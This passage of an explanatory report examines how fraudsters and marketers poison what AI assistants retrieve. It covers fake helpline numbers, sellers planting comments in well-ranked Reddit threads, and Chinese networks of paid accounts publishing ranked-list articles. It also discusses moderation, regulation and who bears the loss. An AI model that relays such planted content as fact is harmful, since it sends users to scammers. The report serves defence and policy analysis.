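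These settings don't stop an intruder who has taken over the site and can change them. The owner then has to fix the weakness that let the intruder in, as well as delete the files. Most owners in the study of clickbait PDFs evidently didn't do both.

Deleting a file doesn't remove cached copies, such as those on the Internet Archive. The deleted text can also stay in a search engine's index until its crawler returns. Zhang and colleagues note that the same delay applies to newly published text, so a fraudster has to wait for a planted page to appear.

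Individual takedowns can still help even when cached copies remain, although Globes concludes that such copies make them "futile". A copy on an obscure site loses the benefit of the university's reputation, though one on the Internet Archive may still rank well. Search engines may also rank older content lower or drop it from the index, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so some copies will become less visible without anyone removing them.

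A phone company could make every published copy of a scam number useless by disconnecting the line, without having to find the pages. The fraudsters would then have to get a new number and publish it all over again. One number Graphika tracked had been in use since at least 2016, so disconnection could interrupt some long-running operations. It would be less effective against fraudsters who change numbers often.

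### A forum that changed its rules

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community for supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy (PPC Land, *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers*, 2026). They said sellers had been secretly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts (404 Media, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). Members can still discuss these subjects in weekly "megathreads", which each gather discussion of one topic (Tech Newsday, *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*, 2026).

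Zhang and colleagues write that the moderation changes came after an early version of their paper on deep-research agents became public, but this doesn't show that the paper prompted the ban. The moderators said they imposed the ban because of the sellers' behaviour, and 404 Media covered the research about a week after it reported the ban.

The new rule should make planting harder. A thread whose title is a buyer's question can rank for that question for years, whereas a comment in a megathread is one of many under a general title. Moderators also have fewer threads to watch. But the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested adds text to threads that already rank well, and a ban on new posts doesn't stop people from commenting on old threads. The rule also makes honest members' discussions harder to find.

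404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* questions whether volunteers can protect their communities in the long run. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how long planted comments would survive moderation. They cite a study by Corsi and colleagues in which well-organised Reddit communities moderated themselves much more than others did, and some of the others consistently upvoted unreliable content. They also mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history went unexposed for more than a decade.

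Fake helplines may be easier to police than false history or praise for a peptide. A forum could hold any comment containing a phone number until a moderator checks it, although the filter would have to recognise disguised digits.

### China's campaign against paid placement

China has gone further than warnings. On 30 April 2026, about six weeks after the state broadcaster's consumer-rights programme about an invented product, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, began a campaign against the misuse of AI. Tang and colleagues report that the campaign's second bulletin, on 2 September, named malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning. The regulator's term covers articles that assistants retrieve from the web as well as text that corrupts a model's training.

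China's existing Advertising Law could apply to planted web content. It requires adverts to be recognisable as adverts, and an official guide from August 2024 applies this to online articles that promote a product without a label. The regulator therefore doesn't need to prove that a paid article is false, which helps when a claim is hard to disprove, such as that a bicycle is the best on the market. The labelling rule adds little against fake helplines, which are fraudulent with or without a label.

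The network of paid accounts that Tang and colleagues studied relied less on ranked lists after the broadcast. Among 135 accounts that had posted at least 20 placements both before and after it, 60 per cent reduced their share of ranked lists, and ranked lists fell from 54 to 40 per cent of their combined output. But the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall.

The bicycle brand's campaign kept its rankings for longer. They made up 87 of its 118 placements from March to August. The campaign switched in early September, around the time of the regulator's bulletin.

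Tang and colleagues caution that this timing doesn't prove that either the broadcast or the bulletin caused the change. The vendors may have been trying to avoid detection, or their clients may have wanted a different kind of article. The two changes also happened far apart, so other causes are possible. If the publicity and enforcement were responsible, they changed the style of the articles but didn't reduce the number of accounts that published them.

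The vendors also remained easy to find. In October, the researchers asked assistants which GEO vendors were good, and 21 of 25 answers named at least one that had appeared in the network's promotional articles. These vendors may have paid to influence the assistants, but they may not all be breaking the law, since the bulletin named only malicious marketing.

Tang and colleagues suggest that regulators pursue the agencies and their pools of accounts. Chinese actions so far have targeted individual vendors and articles. Removing one article has little effect on a campaign like the bicycle brand's, which used 188 accounts.

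### Who bears the loss

National Trading Standards warned British shoppers about the fake shops that Ask Silver had found. In the United States, the FBI generally advises people to pause before acting, and iDrop News' *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* applies that advice to phone numbers from AI search. The safest course is to take a support number from the company's own app, a bill or a website whose address you already know, and to stop if the person who answers asks for remote access to your device.

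Consumer NZ argues that Google isn't liable in New Zealand when someone misses a warning and loses money to a scam, so the loss falls on the victim or the victim's bank. Some victims elsewhere have recovered their money, including Rivlin and Dave Gaudreau, the Canadian who had asked Meta AI about a support number.

Consumer NZ thinks businesses should be responsible for what their AI tells people, and cites a 2024 ruling by a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot had told a customer that he could pay the full fare and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

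The Air Canada ruling doesn't apply straightforwardly to fake helplines. The airline's chatbot was describing its own fares to a customer, while an AI Overview that gives a false number for Royal Caribbean is summarising other people's pages about a company that Google doesn't run. Google could argue that the fraudster deceived it too, whereas nobody had deceived Air Canada about its own discount policy.

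Two cases come closer. Meta AI told Gaudreau that a scammer's number belonged to Meta, and Google's AI Overview told the Consumer NZ writer that a scammer's email address belonged to Google. In both, the company's product gave false information about how the company contacts its customers, which the company could have checked against its records. A tribunal that followed the Air Canada reasoning might well find against the company, though a decision in one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

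Consumer NZ wants a national scheme that would require banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms to act against scams and make them liable if they failed. The scheme would be well suited to helpline fraud, because banks control the payment, telecommunications companies control the phone line and platforms control the assistant's answer. It would also give search companies a financial reason to investigate reports like Dark Sourcery's. The main risk is that companies facing liability for wrong numbers might stop their assistants from giving out any phone numbers, including correct ones that people need urgently.
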